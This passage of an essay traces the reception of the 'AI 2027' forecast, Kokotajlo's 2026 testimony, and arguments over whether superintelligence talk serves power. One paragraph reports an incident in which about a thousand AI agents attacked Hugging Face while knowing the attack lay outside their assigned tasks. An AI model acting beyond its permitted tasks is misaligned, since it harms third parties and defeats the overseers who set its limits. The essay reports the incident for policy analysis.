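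The title had a similar effect, although the group's median dates were later than 2027. In November 2025, seven months after publication, the group added a note to the website to correct the misunderstanding. By then the scenario had a large audience. 80,000 Hours estimates that about a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and video versions have had millions of views.

Journalists made the link with fiction explicit. Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, introduced Kokotajlo to New York Times listeners that May by asking when Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, would be fully operational. The headline was "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". According to a podcast from Lawfare, a site on law and national security, some specialist reviewers admired the report's creativity while others questioned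 its methods.

After the group published later dates in December 2025, the Romanian news site Antena 3 ran the story under the headline *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* (roughly, "The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon"). The group had mainly revised its forecast for automated coding. The article, which relays reporting by The Guardian, quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calling the scenario a work of fiction.

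The Guardian also reported that Vice President Vance appeared to refer to *AI 2027* in a May 2025 interview while discussing an AI arms race with China. Axios' *First look* (2026) says that he read it. People who hoped the scenario would win support for a pause disagreed about his remarks. Some thought it had failed, because he worried that China would not pause too. Others were amazed that a vice president would consider a pause at all.

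In 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues said that *AI 2027* was not a recommendation. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which aims to keep the group's earlier forecast from coming true. According to Axios, the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories disclose more, and spreading power among more companies and countries.

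In spoken testimony on September 30, 2026, to a Senate subcommittee that deals with disaster management, Kokotajlo gave about a 50 percent chance that companies would automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, reprinted in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He asked for much more openness about what happens inside AI companies, and for the companies to move computing power away from automating research. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research, and he suggested 10 percent as an example of a lower share.

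Kokotajlo relied on a recent incident and did not mention *AI 2027*. In that incident, about a thousand AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, even though they knew this was outside their assigned tasks. He complained that METR had been allowed to investigate only one of several such incidents, and only for six days. He compared this to investigating one death at Jurassic Park without being able to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. *ABD Senatosunda uzmanlar, süper zeka yarışının tehlikelerine karşı uyardı*, a Turkish news report on the hearing, describes similar warnings by witnesses from METR and Apollo Research, which also tests AI models. In October Kokotajlo repeated his call for openness and a slower pace to the New York City Council, according to RTTNews' *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026).

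*AI 2027* reached a very large audience, including the vice president, and gave forecasters a common timetable that they use to measure progress, whether or not they believe the story's ending. Redwood Research used a compressed version of the timetable to check Anthropic's prediction, and Lifland's group now describes real events as months ahead of or behind the scenario.

The scenario's effect on decisions is much harder to establish. Senators might have invited Kokotajlo without it, because he was a former OpenAI forecaster who had given up valuable shares to speak freely. The Hugging Face attack also gave them a reason to hold a hearing, whatever he had written. The Trump administration still opposed binding AI regulation more than a year after Vance read the scenario. Forecasters also shortened their timelines in 2026, but they did so in response to data from METR and Anthropic that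 they would have seen without the scenario. Showing that it changed a decision would require a memo or email in which an official or executive gives it as a reason, comparable to Altman's 2015 email to Musk.

### The case that superintelligence talk serves power

Many critics focus more on who gains from the forecasts than on whether they are right. In the December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan observes that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are also building it. He argues that once the public accepts AGI as inevitable, people stop asking whether anyone should build it, and a small group of technologists gets to decide the future. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* says that claims about AI's transformative effects are central to AI companies' sales pitch to investors. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* compares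 AGI talk to religious prophecy and says that it encourages "faith-based investment" in data centers. The journalist Will Douglas Heaven goes furthest, writing that AGI "is a lot like a conspiracy theory" (quoted in Machine Learning Times).

Critics also argue that talk about the future draws attention away from the present. Hanna and Bender give the example of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said that people shouldn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI would solve climate change. The criticism is serious because accepting Schmidt's argument means treating AGI as a planning assumption, and if AGI doesn't solve climate change, the emissions will have made it worse.

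Belsunces Gonçalves offers the most developed theory of why such talk lasts. What he calls "deep hype" promises to transform civilization at some vague future date. Nobody can check that promise now, so attention and investment continue, whereas ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints. He identifies nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain this promise, drawing on public statements by AI leaders and other documents. Four concern what AGI is, what it would be for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. He adds that a technology with vague uses can survive disappointment better than one with a single purpose, because its promoters can move on to another use.

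This theory describes some predictions well, such as Son's forecast of AI 10,000 times smarter than people. It works less well for predictions that people can soon check, such as Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027. The theory is also hard to test. Belsunces Gonçalves counts both hopes and warnings as hype, and says that promoters benefit from AGI seeming both near and far away, so it is hard to think of a statement about AGI that he would have to count as evidence against the theory.

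The claim that talk of superintelligence diverts attention from present problems is easier to test, and the results are mixed. If it were true, officials who adopted the vocabulary should neglect those problems, but the agenda of Trump's Super Intelligence Force consists mostly of risks from existing systems. Kokotajlo used his five minutes in the Senate to ask for more openness about incidents that had already happened. Neither case is much evidence of what newspapers, charities or universities would otherwise have paid attention to.

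Critics also have a vision of the future. Oldenburg and Papyshev warn that some scholars who study AI's present harms consider those harms too deeply rooted for reform to work. This view can discourage action as much as the belief that superintelligence is inevitable.

### Replies to the critics

An idea's origin in fiction doesn't show whether it is true, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. The physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs, *The World Set Free*, in 1932 and thought of a nuclear chain reaction the following year. Physicists then had to find out whether such a reaction was possible. Most inventions in novels never become real.

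The sociologists' work is still useful for judging that evidence. If a hundred people expect superintelligence by 2030 because they all read the same scenario, their agreement adds little to the scenario's own arguments, but it would add a good deal if they had reached the date from separate data. How a belief spread therefore affects how much weight to give the number of people who hold it, but not whether it is correct.

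Since 2022, forecasters have more often underestimated than overestimated what AI could do. Hype also can't explain this pattern, because it should have led them to overestimate AI. The promoters themselves have a worse record, and Musk's repeated postponements look much as the critics would expect.

Some critics start from the premise that AGI is impossible. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that AGI works as a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", although elsewhere in the paper he describes its feasibility as disputed. He also says that ordinary AI has produced real results, while belief in AGI often continues without tangible progress. This claim was easier to defend in 2025 than in 2026, when AI helped to settle problems that had defeated mathematicians for generations and took over a growing share of AI research.

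Those results don't prove that AGI is close, or even possible, and OpenAI's agents still fail at much of the research they are given. But anyone who argues that AGI is a fiction now has to say which abilities AI will never acquire, and why the methods that produced the recent results won't lead to them.

The critics' political argument does not depend on superintelligence being impossible. O'Sullivan asks who should decide whether to build it, and Fisher and Severini want a wider range of experts to take part in debates about AI's future. The decision to build superintelligence arises only if it is possible, and the more feasible superintelligence becomes, the stronger the case for not leaving that decision to a few companies.
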